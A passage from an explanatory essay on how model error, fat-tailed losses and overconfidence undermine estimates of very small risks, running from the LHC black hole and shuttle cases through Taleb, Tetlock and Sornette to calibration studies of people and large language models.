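- If they neither evaporated nor kept their charge, they would either grow too slowly to matter or have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

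Giddings and Mangano published no probability, but wrote that there was "no risk of any significance whatsoever". In a talk, Mangano mentioned a figure below 10⁻⁴⁰. Johnson explains in a note that this was the chance that a particular star would have survived if the laws of physics allowed the collider to make dangerous black holes. It is the probability of the evidence if the danger were real, and it depends on the astrophysics being right. Johnson also cites a 2007 *New Yorker* article in which CERN's chief science officer said that officials had instructions to call the probability of disaster zero, not "very small".

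Ord and colleagues calculated that, with 6.5 billion people alive and a limit of 1,000 expected deaths, the collider would be acceptable only if the probability of disaster was below about 1.5 in 10 million. Even if the safety argument had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of a serious flaw, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They considered it too bold to assume that it was this low without a substantive argument, and concluded that the 2008 report should not be the final safety assessment. They did not claim that the collider was dangerous, and they praised the report's layered arguments.

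A physicist could answer that 0.15% is too high. A disaster would require space to have extra dimensions and the black holes to form, fail to evaporate, lose their charge and grow quickly. If these five conditions were independent and each had a 10% chance, the chance of all five would be 1 in 100,000. This is the kind of supporting argument that Ord and colleagues asked for, though somebody would have to check it too.

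### The space shuttle

The space shuttle Challenger broke up in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. The physicist Richard Feynman later compared NASA's estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle on any one flight in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*. Management put it at about 1 in 100,000, and working engineers put it at about 1 in 100. At management's figure, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose one.

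The record of past rockets did not support such a figure. Of nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets, 121 had failed. Feynman thought mature designs might fail 1 time in 50, or less than 1 time in 100 with special care. NASA officials answered that those rockets had carried no people, and that for a manned vehicle "the probability of mission success is necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman asked whether they meant that it was close to 1 or that it ought to be.

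Officials could point to 24 flights without a loss, but the calculation behind the rule of three puts the 95% upper limit after such a record at about 12% per flight. There had also been warning signs. Rubber seals called O-rings kept hot gas inside the booster rockets, and on an earlier flight the gas had eroded one of them to a depth of a third of its radius. In a test, a ring had failed only when cut a full radius deep, so officials claimed a "safety factor of three". Feynman objected that the designers had not meant the rings to erode at all. NASA predicted the erosion with a curve fitted to earlier measurements, but some of those measurements were twice as high as the curve. Nobody understood why the erosion varied. In the terms of Ord and colleagues, this was mainly a failure of the model.

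After the loss of Columbia, The New York Times (2005) gave the shuttle's record as 2 losses in 113 flights, or 1 in 57. If the risk was the same on every flight, this record is about 330,000 times more likely with a risk of 1 in 100 than with management's figure of 1 in 100,000. Someone who started with odds of 1,000 to 1 in favor of management's figure should have ended with odds of about 330 to 1 against it.

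The risk actually varied between flights. NASA's Teri Hamlin recalculated it with 30 years of hindsight in *Shuttle Risk Progression* (2011) and found that it had barely fallen over the first 25 flights. It fell considerably only after accidents had revealed its main causes. *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* (Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, 2014) gives her estimate for the first flight as 1 in 12. It adds that just before Challenger's last flight, the real risk was about five times what a detailed model would have given at the time. So even careful modelers would have been too optimistic, though by far less than management was.

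### Twenty-five standard deviations

In the week of August 6, 2007, hedge funds that chose shares by computer model suddenly lost large sums. Dowd, Cotter and colleagues (2008) report in *How Unlucky is 25-Sigma?* that one Goldman Sachs fund was down 27% since the start of the year. The bank's chief financial officer, David Viniar, said the bank was seeing "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row". A standard deviation, or sigma, measures how widely results usually spread around their average.

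In his 2009 speech *Why Banks Failed the Stress Test*, Andrew Haldane, then a Bank of England director, calculated how rare large daily losses would be if they followed a bell curve. A 7.26-sigma loss would occur about once in the age of the universe, and a 25-sigma loss once in 6 × 10¹²⁴ such ages. He preferred a simpler explanation for such losses, that "the model was wrong". Wittgenstein's ruler supports him. Even a rival model that gave the 25-sigma loss a probability of one in a trillion would have made it more than 10¹⁰⁰ times likelier than the bell curve did.

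Viniar may have meant only that the moves were enormous by the usual measure, which is true. Others have used such figures as an excuse. Taleb heard two partners in Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund that collapsed in 1998, call its losses a "10 sigma" event, and he thought they were denying incompetence. In January 2015, Viniar's successor called a jump in the Swiss franc "something like a 20-plus standard deviation move". Business Standard's *Fat-tailed statements* ridiculed the remark.

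Part of the trouble was that, as Haldane notes, many banks had fitted their models to data from the calm decade before 2007. Judged by that decade, the British stock market's fall in October 1987 would have been a 6.5-sigma event, and the worst month of the South Sea Bubble in 1720 would have been a 12.7-sigma event.

The models also left out what other traders would do. Khandani and Lo (2007), in *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?*, suggest that one or more large funds had to sell quickly, perhaps to cover losses on mortgages. The sales would have moved prices against every fund with similar holdings and led some of those funds to sell too. Khandani and Lo worked from simulations and public data and call the hypothesis tentative, but it fits the timing, including a sharp partial recovery on August 10. If they are right, the losses on successive days had a common cause, and it was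 a mistake to treat them as independent.

### Objections to the correction

The easiest objection to the formula is that its inputs are guesses. Ord and colleagues agree that nobody can find accurate values for P(not-A) and P(X | not-A), but say that crude ones are enough to change how we see the original estimate. A reader who gives the report a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed can keep its estimate of one in a billion only with a reason to think that the catastrophe would have a probability well below one in a million even if the report were flawed. However, the guesses hardly settle which figure should replace one in a billion. Guesses of 1 in 100 for P(not-A) and 1 in 10 for P(X | not-A) give about 1 in 1,000, while 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000 give about 2 in a billion.

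Past failures can narrow the range. Benjamin and colleagues compare a 1975 study, which predicted one core meltdown per 20,000 years of running a nuclear reactor, with the three that happened in about 15,000 reactor-years worldwide, about four times the predicted rate. For new systems, they suggest adding a margin of one to nine times the known risk, with the largest margins for untried technology built in a hurry. Three meltdowns are a very small sample, and most of their other data come from spaceflight. Still, these corrections are far smaller than the thousandfold one in the example, as we would expect from the formula, because the original estimates were much larger.

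Doubt about an argument pulls extreme probabilities toward the middle. If the report estimates a risk at one in a billion, practically any probability that applies when its argument fails will be higher, and if the estimate is near 1, practically any such probability will be lower. For moderate probabilities, Ord and colleagues accept the objection that doubt could just as well lower a risk as raise it.

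Lotteries are one exception to this limit. Ord and colleagues, citing Yudkowsky, mention that nobody could run a lottery if people could not correctly predict probabilities below one in a million. Suppose ten million people each hold one ticket, and exactly one ticket wins. If the draw is fair, each ticket has a one in ten million chance. Even if the draw is unfair in some unknown way, the chances of all the tickets still add up to 1, so someone with no idea which tickets it favors should still give her own ticket a one in ten million chance.

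The correction could itself be a mistake, as Ord and colleagues point out. Suppose there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and that readers should take the report's one in a billion at face value. The average is then

0.9 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.1 × 10⁻⁶ ≈ 10⁻⁷

This is still a hundred times the report's figure. For the dam, the same 90% doubt about the correction would lower the chance of collapse from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 10,000, which is also about a hundred times the model's one in a million.

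One objection is that the argument forbids everything, because nobody can prove that dropping a pencil will not destroy the world. Ord and colleagues reply that without any plausible mechanism, *not* dropping the pencil seems just as likely to destroy it, so the two risks cancel out. Price (2023) discusses a similar objection in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, an essay about risks from AI, and says that any practical answer has to rely on the expertise of the people who raise the concern. The black hole case is less clear than the pencil because physicists took the proposed mechanism seriously enough to study it, and judging how much weight to give such a mechanism takes expert knowledge that most readers of a safety report don't have.

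### Independent arguments

No argument can remove all doubt about its own soundness, but a second argument can reduce the doubt about their shared conclusion. Suppose two independent arguments show that a catastrophe is very unlikely, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed. The chance that both are flawed is one in a million. If the catastrophe would have a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening in that case, the possibility of error adds one in a billion to the risk. With only one argument, it would add one in a million.

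A second argument helps much less if it shares an assumption with the first. Suppose each argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing, which includes a 1 in 10,000 chance that a theory they both use is inadequate. The probability that both fail is then about 1 in 10,000, so the second argument reduces the doubt tenfold, rather than the thousandfold it would if the arguments were independent. The reports of black swans had the same weakness when a single hoax could have produced all of them.

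Several people can also check the same work and miss the same mistake. In 2007, one of the magnet units for the Large Hadron Collider burst during a test. The director of Fermilab, the American laboratory that had built it, said that his engineers had missed "some very simple balance of forces", and that nobody had caught the mistake in four engineering reviews between 1998 and 2002.

Feynman describes a better arrangement in the shuttle's computers. Four identical machines ran the same program and compared results, so that three could outvote one that broke down. Voting could not catch a mistake in the program, because all four would make it. To find such mistakes, NASA relied on a separate group that tested the software as a suspicious customer would. A fifth, independent computer could control the shuttle's descent if more than two of the others failed. Feynman considered the software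 testing excellent and warned against managers' suggestions to cut it back.

Ord and colleagues recommend something similar for risk estimates. They want other people to repeat the calculations, and one team to try to show that the danger is real while another assesses it objectively. They also recommend testing a model on smaller, more common accidents, which happen often enough to show whether its probabilities are right. CERN's safety group in 2007 was less independent than this, since according to Johnson all five members were physicists from the laboratory's own theory division.

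## Taleb's argument about rare events with large consequences

Allowing for model error raised the estimated chance of a dam collapse from 1 in 1,000,000 to about 1 in 1,000. Neither figure depends on how many people live below the dam. Taleb argues that in many decisions the size of a loss matters more than its probability and is much harder to estimate. If he is right, people who work hard on their probabilities would often do better to work on estimating the size of the loss.

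### Forecasts and payoffs

In *On the Statistical Differences between Binary Forecasts and Real World Payoffs*, Taleb (2020) retells a story from one of his earlier books. A manager asks a trader whether the market will go up or down, and the trader confidently answers "up". The manager then looks at the firm's positions and gets angry, because the trader has bet on a fall.

A trader can think the market will probably rise and still bet on a fall without contradicting himself. Suppose he thinks the market has a 90% chance of rising by 1% next week and a 10% chance of falling by 20%. The average change is 0.9 × 1% − 0.1 × 20% = −1.1%, so he expects to make money on average by betting on a fall.

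A *binary forecast* concerns something that either happens or doesn't, such as a candidate winning a referendum campaign or a patient surviving an operation. An *open-ended payoff* depends on the size of an outcome that has no known upper limit. Taleb's examples include deaths in a war, sales of a new product and losses in a market crash. He remarks elsewhere that many people predicted the First World War, but nobody predicted its magnitude.

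Someone can therefore be right about an event and still be ruined by it. By Taleb's account, Morgan Stanley foresaw a collapse in the property market in 2007 and placed bets to protect itself. The bets would make money if prices fell mildly but lose a great deal if they fell further. When the market collapsed, the bank lost $10 billion on them.

The probability of an event and the payoff from it can even move in opposite directions. A start-up's future value might average £100 million and follow a lognormal distribution, a curve with a long upper tail. If the spread (the standard deviation of the logarithm) is 1, the company has a 31% chance of beating its average, and the outcomes above the average contribute £69 million of the £100 million. If the spread is 4, the chance is only 2%, but those outcomes contribute £98 million. An investor who compared two such companies by their chance of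 beating the average would prefer the one with the smaller spread, although both are worth the same on average.

### The tail ratio

Taleb measures the gap between forecasts and payoffs with a ratio. Let X be the size of a loss and K a threshold. A person who thinks only in terms of events might estimate her expected loss from big events as K times the probability of exceeding K. But losses above K are larger than K, so the true figure has a second part:

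expected loss beyond K = K × P(X > K) + ∫ₖ^∞ P(X > x) dx

Taleb's ratio is the true expected loss divided by the simple estimate, K × P(X > K). The true expected loss here counts any loss X above K in full and counts smaller losses as 0.

With thin tails, such as those of a bell curve, the second part becomes negligible as K grows, and the ratio tends to 1. For a standard bell curve, the ratio is about 1.37 when one result in ten exceeds the threshold, and 1.06 when one in 10,000 does.

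Many fat-tailed quantities roughly follow a *power law*, in which the probability of exceeding K is proportional to K⁻ᵃ when K is large. The exponent *a* controls how quickly extreme values become rare. If it is 3, doubling the threshold makes exceeding it eight times less likely, but if it is 1, only twice. As long as *a* is above 1, the integral works out to K × P(X > K)/(a − 1), so the ratio is

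1 + 1/(a − 1) = a/(a − 1)

This ratio does not fall toward 1 as the threshold rises.

Suppose an insurer sells a policy that pays a factory's whole loss for the year if that loss exceeds £1 million. Her estimate of a 1% chance of a claim is exactly right, and she multiplies it by £1 million to get an expected cost of £10,000.

| Tail of the loss distribution | Ratio | Average claim | True expected cost per year |
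| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| thin, far above the usual loss | about 1 | just over £1 million | about £10,000 |
| power law, a = 3 | 1.5 | £1.5 million | £15,000 |
| power law, a = 2 | 2 | £2 million | £20,000 |
| power law, a = 1.15 | about 7.7 | £7.7 million | £77,000 |

Her forecast is perfectly calibrated in every row, but in the last row a premium of £10,000 would cover only about an eighth of her costs, and improving her 1% forecast would not help. An exponent that low is not unusual. Taleb gives 1.16 for the familiar "80/20" pattern, which comes from Pareto's finding that 20% of Italians owned 80% of the land.

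Didier Sornette, who studies complex systems at ETH Zurich, gives other estimates of the exponent in *Dragon-Kings, Black Swans and the Prediction of Crises* (2009): about 3 for daily movements of the Dow Jones index, 1.5 for the revenues of Hollywood films and 0.4 for the intensity of wars. If the exponent is 1 or less, the integral for the average loss is infinite, and no premium would be high enough. Real losses have a maximum, since the deaths in a war cannot exceed the number of people alive, so the true average is finite. But that average depends mostly on the few cases near the maximum, which nobody has observed.

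When the exponent is low, a small error in it also changes the ratio a lot. If the insurer uses 1.15 and the true value is 1.1, the ratio is 11 and her expected cost is £110,000, 43% more than she thought. In *The Fourth Quadrant* (Taleb, 2008), Taleb estimated exponents from about 40,000 samples of economic data and found an average error of more than 1.

### Games and samples

Taleb calls treating real risks like games of chance the *ludic fallacy*, from the Latin word for a game. Everybody in a casino knows the probabilities and the most they can lose, but people facing real risks usually have to work out both.

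Taleb accuses psychologists of this fallacy. In experiments by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, people gave small probabilities too much weight when a gamble had a single fixed payoff. Taleb accepts that result, but objects when researchers conclude from it that people exaggerate the risk of disasters. Someone who treats a 1% chance of a £1 million loss as though it were 7.7% looks irrational if the loss is always £1 million. If the losses follow a power law with an exponent of 1.15, she has the expected loss right. This shows only that the experiments don't prove she is mistaken about disasters. She might have arrived at 7.7% out of panic, and someone else might have settled on 50%.

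Experience often fails to correct an underestimate of risk, because most samples from a fat-tailed process make the process look safer than it is. In the last row of the insurer's table, half of all claims are below £1.8 million and about 90% are below the average of £7.7 million. There is a 60% chance that the first five claims are all below the average. The insurer's records will usually understate her costs even if her claims are exchangeable, with no planned change like the farmer's killing of the turkey.

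More data improves estimates of fat-tailed variables, but very slowly. Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo (2020) say in *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables* that for a variable following the 80/20 rule, it would take about 10¹⁴ observations to make the sample average as reliable as the average of 30 observations from a bell curve. Taleb's 2008 essay gives the example of a portfolio exposed to British interest rates. Close to 99% of the portfolio's variation over 20 years came from the day the European Monetary System collapsed. An analyst whose data ended the day before would have seen very little variation.

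### The fourth quadrant

Taleb combines the two distinctions into a map of where statistics can be trusted.

| | Thin tails | Fat tails |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Only whether it happens matters** | First quadrant: statistics works extremely well | Second quadrant: usable, but few real decisions are this simple |
| **How much happens matters** | Third quadrant: statistics works surprisingly well | Fourth quadrant: don't rely on statistical estimates |

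If Taleb doesn't know what distribution a quantity follows, he puts it in the fat-tailed column to be safe. He tells people to use the best model they can find in the first three quadrants. In the fourth, he tells them to change their exposure so that they no longer need a good estimate, and he calls this "clipping tails".

The insurer can do this by capping each payout at £10 million. She still doesn't know the exponent, but it now has much less effect on her expected cost per policy, which is about £29,500 if the exponent is 1.15 and £30,600 if it is 1.1. That is a difference of 4%, compared with 43% without the cap. Even at an exponent of exactly 1, where the uncapped policy would be impossible to price, the expected cost is only £33,000.

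The factory's owner now has to bear any loss above the £10 million cap, and if he can't, his creditors or the taxpayer may have to. Taleb's other rules partly address this problem. He recommends keeping spare capital and spare capacity even when they look wasteful, and he warns against paying bankers annual bonuses for bets whose losses may take decades to appear.

### Moving from 1 to 0.999

In the 2020 paper, Taleb writes that "Binary forecasts are not particularly prone to model error", while real-world payoffs are. Taleb and the psychologist Philip Tetlock had made the same point in *On the Difference between Binary Prediction and True Exposure* (2013), where they call yes-or-no bets "largely immune" to black swans.

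This is compatible with the argument about flawed models, in which a 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw multiplied a tiny risk by a thousand, because the two claims are about different measures of error. Going from one in a billion to one in a million changes a probability by less than 0.000001, which hardly affects the fair price of a £1 bet. But the same error makes the probability a thousand times larger, which matters when somebody multiplies it by a huge loss. The estimate of the loss can also be wrong by any amount, unlike a probability, which can't be wrong by more than 1.

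Giving up certainty therefore does not by itself protect anyone from a black swan. Suppose the insurer was certain that no factory would ever lose more than £1 million, and she now lowers her credence to 0.999. She can now use Bayes' theorem to update on contrary evidence, and her log loss will stay finite. But if she keeps the same policies and reserves, a £50 million fire will cost her as much as before. To price the 0.001 chance of a loss above £1 million, she also needs to know how large such losses could be. They would add £2,000 to the expected cost of a policy with an exponent of 2, and about £7,700 with an exponent of 1.15.

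An insurance company that caps its payouts can survive a fire it considered impossible. It would need another reason for the cap, though, because anyone certain that large losses cannot happen has no reason to pay for protection against them. Lowering the probability it gives to "no large loss will happen" from 1 to 0.999 removes that obstacle, but the company is protected only if it also reduces what it stands to lose.

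XIV, an investment product that made money when markets were calm, went bust in February 2018 after a sudden jump in volatility. In Taleb's simplified version, a fund earns 1 − x² each day, where x is the day's price movement in standard deviations, and it forecasts that the average movement will be below 1. In one week, the movements are 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 0 and 0. The average is 0.71, so the forecast is correct, and the fund gains 2. In another week, the movements are 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 and 5. The average is again 0.71, so the forecast is again correct, but the fund loses 18.

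### Tetlock's defence of probability forecasts

Tetlock is best known for studying *superforecasters*, people with unusually good records in forecasting tournaments. His collaboration with Taleb did not last. By 2020, Taleb and his coauthors were calling superforecasting a "masquerade", arguing that a tournament of yes-or-no questions provides no useful information about fat tails. They were writing about pandemics, whose death tolls they believe follow a power law with an exponent below 1.

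Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022), in *False Dichotomy Alert*, reply that the tournaments never had that purpose. An American intelligence research agency funded them to improve analysts' forecasts on questions that would soon be resolved. The organizers chose questions about events they thought had a 10% to 90% chance of happening, such as the fall of the Assad regime in 2013. On more than 400 questions over four years, the superforecasting team's average Brier scores were 25% to 70% lower than those of its rivals, including a prediction market of analysts with access to classified information.

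Tetlock and colleagues see the two programs as complementary. At any given level of skill, a forecaster who catches more threats also raises more false alarms, but a better forecaster raises fewer false alarms while catching the same share of threats. In their illustration, an ordinary forecaster who catches half of all real threats raises false alarms in 31% of harmless cases, compared with only 16% for a superforecaster. How many false alarms to tolerate is a separate question of values, and they are happy for Taleb to argue for caution on it.

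The same illustration also partly supports Taleb. To catch 99% of threats, the ordinary forecaster has to raise false alarms in 96% of harmless cases and the superforecaster in 90%. Skill helps less as the policy becomes more cautious, but it still helps here, since the superforecaster can dismiss 10% of the harmless cases and the ordinary forecaster only 4%.

Tetlock and colleagues' best argument concerns precaution. For threats that multiply and endanger a whole system, such as contagious diseases, Taleb and his coauthors demand evidence that something is harmless before anyone accepts the risk. They also say that some claims of risk are frivolous. Tetlock and colleagues ask how anyone can identify the frivolous ones without judging how probable they are. Without such judgments, anybody with a worst-case story could veto genetically modified crops or the Large Hadron Collider. Taleb and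 his coauthors compare precaution to getting off a plane when you doubt the pilot's skill. That is good advice because getting off requires little sacrifice. Preparing for every conceivable catastrophe would require far more, so somebody has to choose which ones to prepare for.

In *The Probability Conflation*, Taleb, Richman and colleagues (2023) deny that the 2013 paper called the two approaches complementary, and say it meant the opposite. They also point out that a small error in the probability of an event can correspond to a very large error in the size of the event. Suppose a town builds a wall against a flood expected once in a thousand years, but floods of that height come twice as often. To give the intended protection, the wall would need to be 26% higher if flood heights followed a power law with an exponent of 3, and four times as high if the exponent were 0.5.

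They then ask what difference it would make to anyone to refine the chance of a conflict in the South China Sea from 15% to 17%. Tetlock and colleagues had offered an example that is harder to dismiss. They suggest that in the autumn of 2019, an intelligence briefing might have led a president to raise his probability of a pandemic in 2020 from 1% to 10%. If the likely severity stayed the same, expected deaths would have risen tenfold, whatever that severity was. The president could have seen that he should buy more masks without knowing the exponent. Taleb's start-up example shows that this argument fails if the news also changes the spread of possible outcomes. Early reports of an outbreak, however, mainly concern whether a pandemic is coming.

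Neither side has shown that forecasters can estimate very small probabilities well. Tetlock and colleagues expect the benefits of their training to fall toward zero as events become rarer, and admit that nobody knows how quickly. It could take centuries to find out who is well calibrated about disasters that happen once in a thousand years. They argue that forecasters should try to improve such judgments because people who set priorities make them anyway. The tournament record offers little guidance to a forecaster choosing between 99% and 100%, because its questions were chosen to avoid that range.

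### Dragon-kings

Sornette makes a different objection to Taleb. He thinks that many of the largest events have a different origin from smaller ones, and that the processes behind them often give some warning. He calls these events *dragon-kings*. By contrast, if a huge earthquake is just a small one that happened not to stop, nothing distinguishes it beforehand, and nobody can predict it.

An event that is too large for the power law that fits the others may be a dragon-king. The sizes of French cities follow such a law closely, except for Paris, which is several times larger than the law predicts. Sornette attributes this to centuries of centralized government. When engineers put a composite material under strain, the small cracks follow a power law too, but the final break releases far more energy than any of them.

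Stock market crashes fit the pattern only if losses on consecutive days are counted together. The Nasdaq index fell 10% in one day about once every four years, or roughly one trading day in 1,000. If daily falls were independent, three such days in a row would have a probability of one in a billion and happen about once in 4 million years. Yet markets have often lost that much in a few days, because in a crash each fall helps to cause the next.

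Sornette says that bubbles can be detected before they burst, because prices grow at an accelerating rate as investors copy one another. On October 19, 2007, he told a hedge fund conference that a bubble in Chinese shares would end by early 2008. The index fell by 20% about a month later, and by more than 65% over the following six months. *Mastering Uncertainty* (2025) also cites a warning given before American house prices peaked in 2006, and calls black swans in finance a myth.

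These successes are hard to judge without a full count of false alarms. *Black swans or dragon kings* (2011), an independent test, examined natural disasters, financial crashes and spikes in electricity prices. It found events beyond the power law, but described the claim that they are easier to predict as controversial and unproven. It mentioned one encouraging case, in which information about spare generating capacity helps predict when electricity prices will jump.

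Sornette's claim conflicts with Taleb's less than it first appears. *Prediction* (2010) calls dragon-kings a "frontal refutal" of black swans, but it treats black swans as large draws from a known power law, which Taleb calls grey swans. Sornette also says his method predicts the end of a bubble and not a crash, since prices may level off or decline slowly instead. So even a correct warning does not establish how much anyone will lose. Morgan Stanley, for example, was right that the property market would collapse, but it also needed to know how far prices would fall.

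### The charge of hindsight

A common complaint about black swans is that the concept explains events only after they happen. Nobody can name the next one, since an event that people can name is no longer outside their expectations. After a disaster, the label is a convenient excuse for anyone who should have seen it coming. Tetlock and colleagues raise a version of this worry about COVID-19, which they call only a "grayish" swan because textbooks had warned of such a pandemic 20 years earlier. Taleb, who called the pandemic a white swan, would agree that there was no excuse for failing to see it coming.

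Taleb's main reply is that he can identify dangerous positions in advance, even though he can't predict which event will expose them. The map of the four quadrants is meant to help identify these positions. In 2006, he wrote that the American mortgage company Fannie Mae seemed to be "sitting on a barrel of dynamite", and by September 2008 he could list it among the failures. He had looked at what the company stood to lose if its assumptions were wrong, without predicting when or why it would fail.

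One success proves little, and Taleb's reply to Tetlock and colleagues implies that he would have to agree. When they challenged him to publish the results of his investment strategies, he and his coauthors replied that a single track record cannot support a general claim. A warning without a date is also hard to refute, because if a bank he considers fragile survives for 30 years, he can say it was lucky. His claim about fragility is easier to test across many banks, since those with large open-ended exposures should fail more often in a crisis than those with capped ones.

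Others complain that Taleb takes away people's risk measures and offers nothing in return. He answers that a pilot is better off with no instrument than with a faulty one, and that telling him the plane is defective can save lives. In *Report on the Effectiveness and Possible Side Effects of the Office*, his testimony to a congressional committee, Taleb applied this argument to the Office of Financial Research, a new government body for measuring financial risk. He said that nobody could measure black swan risks in a way that predicts anything, and that the financial system had to become robust enough not to need such predictions.

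## How often people and language models are wrong when they are certain

Everyday claims are much easier to check than claims about very rare disasters, because researchers can collect many answers that somebody called certain and count the wrong ones.

### People who said they could not be wrong

In Experiment 1 of *Knowing with Certainty* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1977), 361 people answered general-knowledge questions, such as whether absinthe is a liqueur or a precious stone, and gave the probability that they were right. Some chose between two answers, while others had to supply their own. Depending on the format, the answers given a probability of 1.00 were right 72% to 83% of the time. Rounding cannot explain these errors. If people had rounded probabilities of 99.5% or more up to 1.00, at most about one in 200 of these answers should have been wrong, but at least one in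 six were.

Other groups stated odds instead of probabilities. The researchers worried that people might not understand large odds, so they explained them at length to some of these groups. When people gave odds of a million to one that their answer was correct, they were right 90% of the time in Experiment 2, 96% in Experiment 3 and 94% in Experiment 4. At those odds they should have been wrong once in a million answers, but they were wrong 40,000 to 100,000 times as often.

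To test whether people meant it when they gave odds like "a million to one", the researchers offered them a game based on the answers to which they had given odds of 50 to 1 or more. For each of these answers, the experimenter would draw a chip from a bag of 100 white chips and 2 red ones, then put it back. The player would receive $1 for every red chip and pay $1 for every wrong answer. A red chip comes up once in 51 draws on average, so people whose odds were accurate could expect at least to break even. But a player with 50 such answers, one in ten of them wrong, would receive about $1 on average and pay $5. Most people agreed to play, which suggests they meant the odds they gave, even though they could expect to lose money.

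One objection is that quiz questions are often tricky. A question about which of two cities is larger works better in a quiz if the more famous city is smaller, and people who judge by fame will then be confidently wrong. When Gigerenzer, Hoffrage and Kleinbölting (1991) asked people to compare German cities drawn at random, the participants' average confidence matched their accuracy almost exactly. This weakens the claim that people are overconfident in general, but it does less to justify giving an answer a probability of 1, because anyone who does so is also claiming that the question is not a trick.

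### Experts

People who know a subject well can still be wrong when they are certain. For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Tetlock collected about 28,000 forecasts from 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living. Events they said had no chance of happening happened about 15% of the time, and events they called certain did not happen about 25% of the time.

Physicists rarely call a measurement certain, but they publish an error range with it, and a narrow range implies a large error is very unlikely. In 1941, Raymond Birge gave the speed of light as 299,776 kilometres per second, plus or minus 4. The modern value is 299,792, so he was off by about four times his stated error. Henrion and Fischhoff (1986), in *Assessing Uncertainty in Physical Constants*, compared old measurements of this and other constants with later, more accurate ones, and found that physicists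 had repeatedly set their error ranges too narrow.

A far larger comparison, Bailey's *Not Normal* (2017), covered 41,000 measurements of 3,200 quantities in medicine, physics and other fields. If the differences followed a bell curve, fewer than one in a million pairs of measurements of the same quantity would disagree by five standard deviations or more. In some fields, such disagreements were up to 100,000 times as common, or a few percent of comparisons. The differences followed a fat-tailed distribution. Bailey attributes the excess to mistakes and unknown problems. A calculated error range leaves these out, just as a calculated risk leaves out the chance that the argument behind it is flawed.

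Some experts do much better. Murphy and Winkler (1977) found that when weather forecasters in Chicago gave rain a probability of 30%, it rained close to 30% of the time, and most of their other probabilities matched the observed frequencies about as closely. For *Facing Uncertainty in the Game of Bridge*, Keren (1987) asked players during tournaments how likely the declarer was to win the promised number of tricks. The experts were almost perfectly calibrated and the amateurs were overconfident.

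Weather forecasters and bridge players make the same kind of judgment repeatedly and learn whether they were right, forecasters within a day and bridge players within minutes. A political expert may wait ten years and then dispute what happened. This frequent, quick feedback is probably the main reason that forecasters and bridge players are better calibrated. It is also easier to be calibrated about rain, because a forecaster can often honestly answer 30%, while a political expert's clients expect a definite opinion.

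### Expected calibration error

Studies of AI systems usually summarize miscalibration in one number, the *expected calibration error* (ECE). Researchers sort the answers into bins by confidence, usually ten bins of equal width. In each bin, they take the gap between the average confidence and the share of right answers, ignoring whether it is positive or negative. The ECE is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of answers in each bin:

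ECE = Σ (answers in the bin / all answers) × |share right − average confidence|

Suppose a model gives 60 answers a confidence of 70% and gets 45 of them right, which is 75%. It gives another 40 answers a confidence of 95% and gets 32 right, which is 80%. Its expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.15 = 0.09.

*Overconfidence* is average confidence minus accuracy over all the answers. Here it is only 3 percentage points, because the model's average confidence is 80% and 77 of its 100 answers are right. Underconfidence in one bin cancels part of the overconfidence in the other.

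A forecaster can have an ECE of 0 without being useful. If 40% of the questions in a set have the answer "yes", someone who says 40% every time has an ECE of 0 but hasn't separated the likely events from the unlikely ones. A forecaster who does separate them gets a better Brier score, so that score helps with this problem. A model can also have a low ECE despite false certainties. If it gives a probability of exactly 1 to 2 answers in 100, and one of the two is wrong, this adds only 0.01 to its ECE, so the certain answers need to be counted separately.

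### Language models on questions with known answers

Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, gave six sets of questions to 11 models. Five were reasoning models (DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, OpenAI's o3 and Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 4), which work through a problem at length before answering. The other six were DeepSeek-V3, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o, Claude Haiku 3 and two sizes of Llama 3.1. The headline result is an average confidence of 88% and an accuracy of 79%. (Weighting the results for each model by the number of questions in each set gives 81% and 72%, which are lower but have the same gap between them.)

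The average conceals large differences in both directions:

| Task | Model | Average confidence | Right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| True-or-false trivia | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99% | 85% |
| Logic puzzles from a law school entrance test | GPT-4o | 86% | 36% |
| The same puzzles | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 98% | 97% |
| Reading questions from a college entrance test | o3 | 76% | 98% |

Michael and colleagues put answers with a confidence of exactly 1.0 in a separate, eleventh bin. They plot the accuracy of those answers, but don't print numbers for it or for how often the models were that confident.

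The trivia results still show how certain a model can be of wrong answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro had an average confidence of 99.35% and got 84.9% of the questions right. Suppose it gave a probability of exactly 1 to every right answer, so that all of its doubt fell on the wrong ones. Its average confidence in the wrong answers would then be

(0.9935 − 0.849) / 0.151 ≈ 0.957

The model's stated confidence averaged at least 95.7% on the roughly one in seven answers it got wrong, since that is the lowest value compatible with the two averages. A user could not have relied on stated confidence to decide which answers to check.

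In one of the six tasks, the researchers gave models an answer, told them it was their own, and asked them to rate their confidence in it. Half of the answers were deliberately false. Claude Sonnet 4's average confidence was 96%, but 52% of the answers were right. Telling the model that it had written the answer may have raised its confidence. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) tested two sizes each of Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 on questions with proposed answers, presented sometimes as the model's own earlier reply and sometimes as a suggestion from the user. The models' confidence in the same answers was 16 to 27 percentage points higher, on average, when the answers were presented as their own, depending on how the researchers asked for it.

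### The hard-easy effect

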